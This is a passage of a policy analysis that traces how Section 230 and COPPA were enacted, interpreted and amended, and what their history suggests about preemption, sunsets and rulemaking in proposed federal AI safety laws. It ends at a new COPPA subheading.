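# How narrow consensus technology statutes have aged, and what that implies for AI legislation

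## What counts as a narrow consensus statute, and how laws age

Between 1996 and 2003, the U.S. Congress passed four limited laws for the young commercial internet. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA (1998), requires websites aimed at children to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The safe harbors of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, or DMCA (1998), protect hosts from copyright damages if they remove material after a copyright owner complains. The CAN-SPAM Act (2003) lets businesses send marketing email until the recipient tells them to stop. All four remain in force, and Congress, agencies and courts have had more than twenty years to improve them, leave them alone or stretch them.

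If a legislature can pass only a modest AI safety law now, that record bears on whether later legislators will build on it or pass nothing more for decades. California, New York and Illinois already require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress is considering federal versions. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which paired such duties with a three-year bar on state laws about AI development. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little.

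Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that a similar bill with narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step", but that the draft as it stood risked "locking in a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely". A narrow law could be a useful first step because agencies need years to build expertise, and officials can use powers already on the books once the politics shift. But states have found AI laws much easier to pass than Congress has, so a federal law that stops them from legislating in 2027, 2028 and 2029 would block the most likely route to stricter rules.

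### Four laws under one label

A narrow consensus statute deals with one problem, or grants one limited protection, and passes with little opposition because the affected industry accepts it, though not always with enthusiasm. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed a century of federal laws on new technologies and found that compromise comes most easily when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. Car makers opposed California's first limits on exhaust emissions in the early 1960s, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own rules.

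If that pattern is general, the industry usually gets a limit on what states can do in exchange for letting a law pass quietly. A law that passes easily is then more likely than the average law to contain a clause that could later get in the way of a better law.

The four internet laws fit the definition reasonably well. Each addressed one problem (user posts, children's data, pirated copies, junk email), and each passed on terms that the main companies affected could accept. Section 230, for example, responded to a disagreement among courts in the 1990s about when an online service was liable for its users' words, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

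Among the narrow consensus statutes, Section 230 and the DMCA safe harbors mainly protect against liability, while COPPA and CAN-SPAM mainly impose duties. An AI safety law that makes developers publish plans and report incidents looks more like COPPA than like Section 230. But if the law also exempts those developers from state law, it protects them too, so the immunity statutes remain relevant. Three of the four laws passed as parts of larger bills, so a lopsided vote for the larger bill is weak evidence of support for the part.

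### The legal parts

Under preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. How much states can still regulate depends on the kind of rule Congress writes.

A floor is a federal minimum that leaves states free to set stricter rules. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which bars states from adopting weaker pollution standards than the federal ones but lets them adopt stronger ones, as states have done. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer promise the same structure for their SAFE AI Act. "Our proposal is a floor – not a ceiling," Jacobs said in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

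A ceiling forbids stricter state rules on the same subject. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed the Obernolte–Trahan draft, included one. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would have kept their generally applicable laws, their laws protecting minors and their rules on how businesses use AI. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for setting one clear standard in place of fifty.

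A federal ceiling can be strict or weak. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that when Congress took over nutrition labeling from the states, it wrote tough rules and let states enforce them but not change them. Less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, Congress replaced it with a far weaker national standard. One body of law can also contain both floors and ceilings. The Clean Air Act generally sets a baseline that states may exceed, but for vehicle emissions Congress overrode state rules in 1967 and let only California ask for a waiver.

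A moratorium bans state laws without putting a federal rule in their place, as the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have done.

A safe harbor protects people and companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. Under the DMCA, a video site owes a studio no damages for a pirated film if it removes the film after the studio complains and meets the law's other terms. Section 230 is more generous because a website has to do almost nothing to qualify.

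A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a statute without waiting for a government agency. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill with such a right, which the Senate passed in January 2026. It would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly made or spread them. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to its summary. When only officials can sue, a law's strength depends on their budgets and priorities in a given year.

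Rulemaking authority lets an agency write and revise binding rules under a statute passed by Congress. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Bullock points out that California's law, which lacks such authority, lets a company comply with a document that addresses the required topics only in general terms, and cites xAI's bare safety plan as an example. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its statute gives no agency explicit authority to define those standards, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors.

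A sunset is a date on which a law, or part of it, expires unless legislators renew it. Under the June 2026 draft, the bar on state laws would have lapsed after three years. Duke University (2022) points out in a one-page guide to preemption that a sunset can cover a single section or a whole act. If only the limit on the states expires, the federal duties survive and the industry has to return to Congress to keep its protection, whereas if the duties expire, the public has to return to Congress to restore them.

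### How a statute changes after it passes

The hopeful view of modest laws has historical support. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argued that Americans have never settled the rules for an important technology all at once. City governments regulated electric power first, and states began to take over in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress passed the Federal Power Act of 1935, which put interstate transmission and wholesale trade under a federal agency and left local sales to the states. Airport noise rules developed through a similar exchange among courts, local governments, Congress and federal agencies, mostly in response to jet engines and crowded airports that nobody could have planned for when aviation began. Bullock concedes that this piecemeal method may be harder for a polarized Congress than it was for earlier ones.

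Amendment is the most visible way a law changes. It requires passage by both chambers of Congress, the president's signature and, for most bills, sixty votes in the Senate. An agency with rulemaking authority can act sooner and revise its own rules. But a later administration can reverse those rules, and Bullock warns that courts have grown skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

Courts change a law by deciding what its words cover. Federal law forbids states to regulate how slaughterhouses operate. California tried to control the treatment of pigs by banning the sale of the meat, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *National Meat Association v. Harris* because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. Small differences in wording therefore matter a lot. CAN-SPAM displaces state laws that "expressly regulate" commercial email, which Bullock reads as a test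 of what the state law explicitly names. The June 2026 AI draft used "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption statute contains, and Bullock expects courts to look past a state law's label to its practical effect.

Courts can also find that a federal statute sets a ceiling on state regulation, even if the statute never mentions the states. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), explains that the Supreme Court has set aside state laws because they conflicted with a federal aim of capping regulation.

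A law can also drift, meaning that its effect changes because the world changes while its text does not. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) observed in *Drift and conversion* that social scientists who study institutions had until recently tended to treat them as fixed. The minimum wage is the standard counterexample, because its protection shrinks as prices rise if Congress leaves the dollar figure alone. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, distinguish drift from conversion and layering, which both require someone to act. In conversion, officials or courts turn an old rule to a new purpose. In layering, legislators keep the old rule and add a new one that alters how it works.

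Drift is common in American politics because blocking an update is far easier than passing one. A company that gains from an aging rule can keep Congress from changing it, out of public view. Drift can also happen without anyone working to block an update, because legislators may lack the votes or have other priorities.

AI bills can become outdated through their compute thresholds. The FRONTIER Act summary defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As computing gets cheaper, that definition will cover more companies. It will also miss models that its drafters would have wanted to cover, because developers will learn to get the same abilities from less computing. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold by rule, which could exclude the extra companies but would not bring in capable models below the threshold.

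Galvin and Hacker followed four policies, on labor, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and found that drift both mobilizes and constrains the people it hurts. They organize for change, but because the old law stays in force, they have to work around it, often in state legislatures or other venues that their opponents do not control, and the workarounds bring problems of their own. After decades of neglect, health care and welfare eventually got a major legislative revision, while labor law and disability insurance did not. The study included only policies that had drifted, so it cannot be used to estimate how often laws drift.

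### Three questions for each law

People can call an older law a success or a failure on almost any evidence, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as each.

1. Was it strengthened, and by Congress, an agency or the courts? The answer is yes if one of them later made companies owe more, narrowed a protection that companies enjoyed, or gave the public better means of enforcement. Fines that rise only with inflation do not count. Nor does a ruling that widens an immunity, even though it makes the statute stronger from the company's side.
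2. Did a weak rule become the lasting default? The answer is yes if a stricter rule was a real option when Congress acted, either as a state law or as a serious rival proposal, and the weaker federal rule still governs ordinary conduct some twenty years later.
3. Did it block successors? It did so legally if its text, or a court's reading of it, struck down stricter state laws or stopped states from passing them. It did so politically if the issue lost its urgency because a law was already on the books.

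The second question requires a real alternative to guard against hindsight. Nearly every law from the 1990s looks thin beside what a legislator would write today, but that alone does not make it a bad bargain. In the first question, it matters who strengthened the law because an agency's improvement is easier to undo than an act of Congress. The answer to more than one question can be yes for the same law. For example, an agency might tighten the rules for the companies a statute covers while the statute keeps states from covering anyone else.

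Political blocking is the hardest of these to establish. Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects, so the absence of a second law proves little. Better evidence would be sponsors who dropped stricter bills once the modest one passed, or opponents who cited the existing law as a reason to do nothing more. Bullock describes a plausible mechanism, arguing that once Congress has removed state regulation, it has less political reason to trade that concession for a federal policy later. But Bullock also thinks that shutting the states out while harms mount could build pressure for heavier regulation than the industry would otherwise have faced. Which effect prevailed has to be determined separately for each law.

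## Section 230 (1996): legal immunity for online platforms

Section 230 grew out of a libel suit. In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service with message boards, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, explain that under ordinary libel law a newspaper is liable for a false accusation it prints, even if someone else made it. A bookstore or newsstand is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. In 1991 a federal judge had compared CompuServe, which did not edit its forums, to a newsstand. But Prodigy ran screening software and had "Board Leaders" who deleted messages that broke its guidelines, and in 1995 a New York trial judge held that this made it a publisher, like a newspaper.

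The ruling gave online services a reason to stop moderating, because a company that moderated its message boards now ran more legal risk than one that ignored them. Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican, called this "backward" on the House floor. He and then-Representative Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote an amendment to protect services that screened out offensive material. The House adopted it 420 to 4 in August 1995.

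The Senate had chosen to protect children more directly, with criminal penalties for sending them indecent material. A conference committee put both approaches into the Communications Decency Act, part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The next year, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions and left Section 230 alone. The two were not strictly a bargain, because Wyden had offered Section 230 as an alternative to the Senate's approach. But Congress enacted them together without making the immunity depend on the criminal penalties, so the industry kept its immunity after the ruling.

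### What the text protects

The core of the statute is one sentence, subsection (c)(1), which forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Courts apply it only if the defendant is a provider or user of such a service, the plaintiff wants to hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information.

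Most defendants easily qualify as a provider or user of an "interactive computer service." Courts have applied the term to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist, and it can include a library or an employer that provides computer access. The harder disputes are often about who provided the information. A company counts as a source if it is "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the material. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a roommate-matching site was a source because it made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The site kept its protection for what users wrote in an open comment box.

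Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Courts have also applied (c)(1) to removals. Because (c)(1) has no good-faith requirement, some defendants avoid any inquiry into their motives.

Under subsection (e), the immunity does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law (copyright has its own regime, in the DMCA), communications privacy law or, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. The subsection also lets states enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but bars claims under state or local laws that are inconsistent with it. For user posts, this bar works much like a state-law moratorium with no expiry date.

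### *Zeran* and the complaint that changes nothing

Congress barred courts from treating a website as a publisher but did not mention distributors, which left open whether a website could be liable as a distributor. Under the newsstand rule, a distributor becomes liable if it learns of a libel and keeps circulating it.

The Fourth Circuit considered that question in Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against America Online (AOL). After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an ad on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts celebrating the attack and listed Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ad, received threatening calls and asked AOL to remove it. An employee promised to do so, but a similar ad took its place. Zeran sued for negligence, arguing that after his complaint AOL was like a newsstand that knew what it was selling.

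In 1997 the court ruled for AOL, reasoning that distributor liability is a form of publisher liability, and that liability triggered by complaints would push services to delete whatever anyone complained about. The ruling bars suits over a service's exercise of "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. Other federal appeals courts largely followed it.

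The court was right to worry about careless deletion, but its reading went well beyond the problem Cox described, which was that *Stratton Oakmont* penalized services for moderating. Congress could have fixed that and kept the newsstand rule. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2020 that a modest reading of the text "is a far cry from what has prevailed in court".

Suppose an anonymous reviewer on a restaurant site falsely claims that a baker was convicted of poisoning customers, and the baker sends the site a court record that disproves it. She can sue the reviewer, but she must first identify them. That usually means suing an unnamed defendant and asking a judge to order the site, and then an internet provider, to hand over records. If the reviewer hid their IP address or lives abroad, the suit may end there.

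She cannot get damages from the site. Under the newsstand rule, her letter would have put the site on notice, and leaving the review up would have exposed it to liability. Under *Zeran*, the site's managers can read the court record, agree that the review is false and still leave it up without becoming liable. Even a judgment against the reviewer might not get the review removed. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that a lawyer who had won such a judgment could not use it to make Yelp remove the reviews.

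The immunity also covers a second user who copies the review to another message board, because Congress protected users as well as providers. It does not cover a headline repeating the accusation if the site's own employee wrote it. If the site removes the review, Section 230 protects it against a suit by the reviewer. The site is therefore free to help the baker by removing the review, but it has no legal reason to do so.

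### FOSTA, the one substantial cut by Congress

Congress has amended Section 230 twice. In 1998 it required services to tell customers about parental-control software. In 2018 it reduced the immunity through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. Its main target was Backpage, a classified-ad site that had used Section 230 to defeat a lawsuit by trafficking victims. The House passed the bill 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2, with Wyden, by then a senator, voting no.

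FOSTA removed platforms' immunity from victims' federal civil suits over sex trafficking and from state prosecutions for equivalent conduct. The law also made it a federal crime to run an online service with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, and let states prosecute the same conduct where prostitution is illegal.

In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that federal prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal charge once. They told the auditors that the law was still fairly new and that older statutes had served them well. One person had sought damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed the suit. Federal agents had seized Backpage days before the president signed FOSTA, and prosecutors relied on older laws in that case. The auditors also found that commercial sex ads had since scattered,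 partly to sites hosted abroad, which made evidence harder to collect.

The GAO's count covered only the new crime. Victims have used the exception for civil suits more often, though courts disagree about its scope. In a 2022 case against Reddit, the Ninth Circuit required victims to show that the website's own conduct violated the trafficking statute. A year later, the Seventh Circuit let a victim sue Salesforce for selling business software to Backpage.

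Sex workers objected that the law made them less safe. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote. Sex workers lost places where they had screened clients and warned each other about violent ones. In a survey published in 2020 by the group Hacking//Hustling, most online respondents reported more financial insecurity and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages are weak evidence.

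Free-speech groups argued that FOSTA's phrase "promote or facilitate" was so vague that websites would delete lawful discussion of sex work. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2023 by reading the crime narrowly, as aiding and abetting prostitution. By then, websites had been making decisions under the broader reading for five years. FOSTA is decent evidence for one of the main arguments for Section 230, that websites facing uncertain legal risk will remove far more than the law requires.

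### Judges narrow what Congress left alone

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the immunity covers a platform's recommendations. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos and that recommending was Google's own act. The justices sent the case back to the lower court because they had just held that a similar claim against Twitter failed under antiterrorism law.

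Lower courts disagree about whether the immunity covers algorithmic recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit revived a suit by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves. The Supreme Court had recently treated the curation of a feed as a platform's own expression, and the Third Circuit reasoned that such expression cannot also be information provided by someone else, which is all the immunity covers. The Second Circuit had reached the opposite result in a 2019 case against Facebook, and the Fourth Circuit did so in 2025. In the 2019 case, Judge Robert Katzmann wrote separately that the immunity now covered activities "undreamt of in 1996" and that it might be time for Congress to reconsider it.

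Some plaintiffs try to avoid this dispute by suing over product design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users wrote. Plaintiffs have since made the same argument about endless scrolling, notifications and weak age checks.

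In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for endangering children and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reported that a judge added $567 million in August. Sinkewicz (2026), in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, reported that the order also required five years of safety measures for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram.

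A Los Angeles jury separately found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July.

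Meta's argument deserves to be taken seriously because an endless feed with no content would not addict anyone, which makes it hard to separate the harm of a design from the appeal of what it delivers. If appeals courts accept the argument, Section 230 will bar many of the design suits. If they reject it, the immunity will still cover the posts, but companies will be liable for much of the software that selects and delivers them.

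On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta*, a case state attorneys general brought over teenage addiction, that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss claims on Section 230 grounds. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court reasoned that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not provide immunity from a lawsuit. A company that loses an early ruling may therefore have to go through a trial before an appeals court can rule that Section 230 protected it.

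In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Cope (2026) argued that Meta can afford the consequences of the ruling but smaller services cannot. Cope expects the smaller services to delete more of their users' speech to avoid being sued. Techdirt complained in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that courts have steadily "chipped away" at the law over the past three or four years while Congress has talked about reform.

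The trial began the following week. On August 26, with the head of Instagram already on the witness stand, Meta settled claims by 47 states for $17 billion. Meta agreed to changes including daily time limits for children, no push notifications during school hours and stronger age checks (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The states had also accused Meta of collecting young children's data without parental consent, so Section 230 was only part of the dispute, and a settlement sets no precedent. But under the older practice of early dismissal, Meta might have been out of the case before trial, without agreeing to these terms.

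In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, the largest judgment of the year, for deceiving the public about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. Section 230 had little bearing on the case because it rested on Meta's own statements, which (c)(1) does not cover. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that Meta plans to appeal, and the state's attorney general expects an appeal to take three or four years.

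### The bill to repeal it

On December 17, 2025, five Republican and five Democratic senators, led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, introduced a bill to repeal the whole section. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has no renewal procedure, so the immunity would end two years after the bill became law unless Congress passed something else. The bill also has to amend ten other parts of federal law, including statutes on trademarks, online gambling and foreign libel judgments, because Congress has repeatedly used Section 230's definitions and protections in other laws.

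At least some of the sponsors want a negotiation more than a repeal. In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), published by Senator Durbin's office, Senator Richard Blumenthal described the choice for companies as "negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever". If the bill passed and Congress did nothing more, the companies would lose their immunity, which would give them a reason to accept a narrower one. But the sponsors must first pass the bill over the companies' opposition.

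Bills to end Section 230's immunity have not come close to passing. The Senate bill was in the Commerce Committee in February 2026 (Worcester, 2026, *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier*). A House bill from Representative Harriet Hageman, which would end the immunity at the end of December 2026, also went to committee. After the New Mexico verdict in March, Medill News Service reported that the Senate bill had not reached the floor. Asked about its chances, Blumenthal said the Kids Online Safety Act, which leaves Section 230 in place, had stronger bipartisan support. A Senate panel approved the Kids Online Safety bill unanimously in August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), but the House had passed its own version.

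Graham died in July, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate. Unless Congress acts in its last weeks, the repeal bill will lapse in early January 2027, and any successor bill will need new lead sponsors.

Some proposals would narrow the law without repealing it. A draft from Senator Warner's office would remove the protection where a company took payment to make speech available or helped fund its creation. It would also make (c)(1) a defense that the company has to prove. The Ninth Circuit has moved partway toward that second change without a vote in Congress.

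### Whether the law aged badly

Supporters of Section 230 start from the principle that people should be responsible for their own words and actions. EFF's *Section 230* (2025) argues that users could not speak freely online without protection for the services that carry their words, from email to Yelp, Etsy and Reddit. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told The Washington Times (2026) that without the law some companies would close their forums, while others would remove huge amounts of material or stop moderating altogether, which is the problem that *Stratton Oakmont* created.

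Much of Section 230's value to a small site is that it lets courts resolve lawsuits quickly. A study that Brannon and Holmes cite found that, through September 2009, nearly all federal rulings on Section 230 that still stood had come before trial. If Congress repealed the law, the First Amendment would still protect some hosting decisions, but Brannon and Holmes judge that its protection is probably narrower than Section 230's.

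Critics reply that the law's beneficiaries have changed. Dick Gephardt, who led the House Democrats when the law passed, supported it then but now says that companies which once described themselves as "a dumb pipe" for other people's content use algorithms to promote it for profit. Senator Amy Klobuchar argues that a law meant to give small companies room to grow now protects some companies worth trillions of dollars. But the immunity also protects small forums, which would close first without it, and this weakens the argument about size.

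The better objection is that Section 230 can protect services that know about a specific harm and ignore it. In the late 2010s Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of Herrick on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Grindr did not stop it despite repeated complaints. Herrick sued over the app's design, much as plaintiffs later sued Meta. Federal courts dismissed the case under Section 230 in 2018 and 2019, which did nothing to encourage moderation.

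Since 2000, hosts in the European Union have lost their protection if they know of illegal material and fail to act quickly. American platforms still operate there at very large scale, which suggests that liability after notice does not necessarily end online conversation. This is weaker evidence about new companies, since most of the big platforms first grew up under the American rule. On balance, the immunity for knowing inaction, which the judges in *Zeran* supplied, has aged badly, while the immunity for material that a site does not know about has aged well. FOSTA shows the danger of narrowing that second immunity carelessly.

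### Text that a machine writes

Generative AI brings back the question of who provided the information. Suppose the restaurant site adds an AI system that summarizes reviews, and its summary states that the baker poisoned customers. If the system repeats the false review, the site can argue that the reviewer provided the information. If it merges two harmless reviews into an accusation that neither contained, the company running the system looks like the creator of the claim, because no other person made it.

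The text favors liability in the second situation, because a company loses protection if it is responsible even "in part" for creating the information. Cox and Wyden have both said the law was not meant to cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch expressed a similar view during the *Gonzalez* argument.

The argument for protecting a model's output under Section 230 is that the output depends on the user's request and on text that other people wrote. Earlier rulings give this argument some support. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected Google when it turned locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map, because the underlying information still came from the locksmiths. That reasoning applies much better to a faithful summary than to an accusation the model made up.

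Defendants in early lawsuits over AI chatbots relied little on Section 230. Character Technologies, sued over a teenager's suicide, argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. OpenAI defeated a Georgia radio host's libel claim in 2025 under ordinary libel law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023 to explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230, but another senator blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote.

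The law is clearer when a person uses AI to make a fake image and posts it on someone else's website. Section 230 generally protects the website because it did not create the image, although the Take It Down Act of 2025 now requires platforms to remove intimate images after a valid complaint.

### Answers to the three questions

Judges have done more than Congress to narrow Section 230's immunity, but only after courts had widened it for more than two decades. Some courts have since begun to cut it back, and the Supreme Court could still reverse those cuts. Congress has narrowed the immunity once, for one subject, and no agency has done so. Cox and Wyden's original amendment would have denied the Federal Communications Commission any new authority over the internet. The conference committee dropped that language, but the final text gave no agency a clear power to write rules. In 2020 the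 first Trump administration asked the commission to reinterpret the section, and the effort ended without a rule.

**A weak rule became the lasting default.** The newsstand rule was a real alternative in 1996, because a federal court had already applied it to CompuServe. Thirty years later, the site in the baker's case still owes her nothing, even after she complains. Congress and the *Zeran* judges share the responsibility, because the judges chose the broader reading and Congress has left it in place for everything except sex trafficking. The Senate's indecency ban was not a real alternative, because it was unconstitutional.

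Section 230 legally blocked successors, because its state-law clause prevents a state legislature from restoring the newsstand rule for online libel, however many of its voters want it. The evidence that it also blocked them politically is mixed. Companies have defended the law, and the nonprofit Issue One counted $61.5 million in lobbying by big technology companies in 2024, though that total covers all subjects. The law's critics also disagree about what should change. Brannon and Holmes describe some bills meant to make sites remove more and others meant to make them remove less. Among the sponsors of the repeal bill, Senator Marsha Blackburn objects that platforms "censor conservative voices", while Durbin objects that they leave up material that harms children. Senators this divided can agree on repeal more easily than on a replacement.

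## COPPA (1998): children's privacy online

In the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to write the detailed rules, and the FTC has since revised them twice. Congress gave no agency the job of keeping Section 230, passed two years earlier, up to date. But Congress has never changed COPPA's two most limiting terms: protection ends at 13, and a general-audience website has no duties to a younger child unless it actually knows the child's age.

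### The bargain of October 1998

In June 1998 the FTC reported to Congress that, of 212 children's websites it had surveyed, 89 percent collected personal information from children and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. Representative Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the House version of a bill to change that, and Senators Richard Bryan and John McCain sponsored the Senate version. Congress enacted the final version in October as one title of a large spending law.

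COPPA applies to commercial websites and online services directed to children under 13, and to general-audience ones with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These companies must post a notice of what they collect. The law is opt-in, so they must also get "verifiable parental consent" before they collect, use or disclose a child's information. Parents can ask to see the information and can stop its further use. A site may not require a child to give more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or contest.

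The industry got several concessions in return, which appear in the existing statutory text reproduced in *Unofficial redline comparison of COPPA 2.0* (Zweifel-Keegan and Hales, 2026). A company that follows industry guidelines approved by the FTC counts as complying with the FTC's rules. The FTC and state attorneys general can sue, but parents cannot. A state must normally notify the FTC before it sues, and it may not sue a company over the same violation while the FTC's case is pending.

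The industry also benefited when Congress left teenagers out of the final law. The Senate bill of July 1998 would have required sites to take reasonable steps to tell teenagers' parents what data they collected and let the parents stop it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that notifying parents each time a 15-year-old signed up for something could discourage teenagers from looking for information.

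The early bills also covered sites that "knowingly" collected children's data, a word that courts can read to include what a company should have known. After hearings, Congress replaced it with "actual knowledge". The FTC recounted that history in 2011, when some advocates wanted a broader test.

Suppose an 11-year-old wants to join a gaming forum meant for all ages. If she enters her real birth date, the forum has actual knowledge of her age and must get a parent's consent before it collects her data. Most forums would rather turn her away. If she then enters a birth year that makes her 15, COPPA no longer protects her on that forum, even if her profile mentions fifth grade, as long as nobody at the company notices. A company that never asks about age is in much the same legal position as one that asks and believes the answer.

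### What the FTC could change, and what it could not

Two open-ended phrases in the statute made the later revisions possible. The definition of personal information covers names, home addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers and any other identifier that the FTC decides would let someone contact a specific person. The definition of parental consent refers to "any reasonable effort (taking into consideration available technology)". The FTC could add advertising cookies and face scans later, so Congress did not have to predict them.

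The first rule took effect in April 2000. It required stronger proof of parental consent, such as a signed form or a credit card transaction, if a site planned to disclose a child's data to others. If the site would only use the data itself, an email from the parent and a follow-up step were enough. The FTC planned to allow the email method for only two years, until better technology arrived, but it extended the deadline and in 2006 kept the method indefinitely.

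The most important revision took effect in July 2013. The FTC added photographs, videos, voice recordings and precise location to the list of personal information, along with persistent identifiers, such as the number in a cookie that lets an advertising company recognize the same device across websites. Until then, a site could track a child around the internet without a parent's consent, provided it did not attach a name or another listed detail. The FTC also made children's sites responsible for data that outside companies collected through them, and applied the rule directly to those companies if they knew the site was for children.

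The third version came from a review that the FTC began in 2019. Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments* (2025) lists the changes, which the FTC published in April 2025, with effect from June 2025 and a main compliance deadline of April 22, 2026:

- Personal information now includes fingerprints, voiceprints, face templates and government identification numbers.
- A parent can agree to a site's collection of data without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service.
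- Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely, and must publish a retention policy with a timeline for deletion.
- Companies need a written security program and written assurances from the outside firms that receive the data.
- The industry programs that certify compliance must publish their members' names and report disciplinary action to the FTC.

Some of the changes relaxed the rule. A site may record a child's voice without consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it at once. A company can now also seek consent by text message. The FTC also proposed covering data derived from a child's voice, gait or face, but dropped the proposal, according to Hunton.

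The commissioners approved these amendments unanimously in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The amendments survived the change of administration, and the FTC published them in April under a Republican chairman.

The FTC could not change the age limit by rule, because the statute defines a child as someone under 13. It could not adopt a "should have known" test either, because the statute specifies actual knowledge. When it proposed the 2013 changes, it did not ask Congress to alter either term. It doubted that parental consent would work for teenagers, who can get online away from home and lie about their age more easily than younger children can.

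### Parents, apps and the limits of consent

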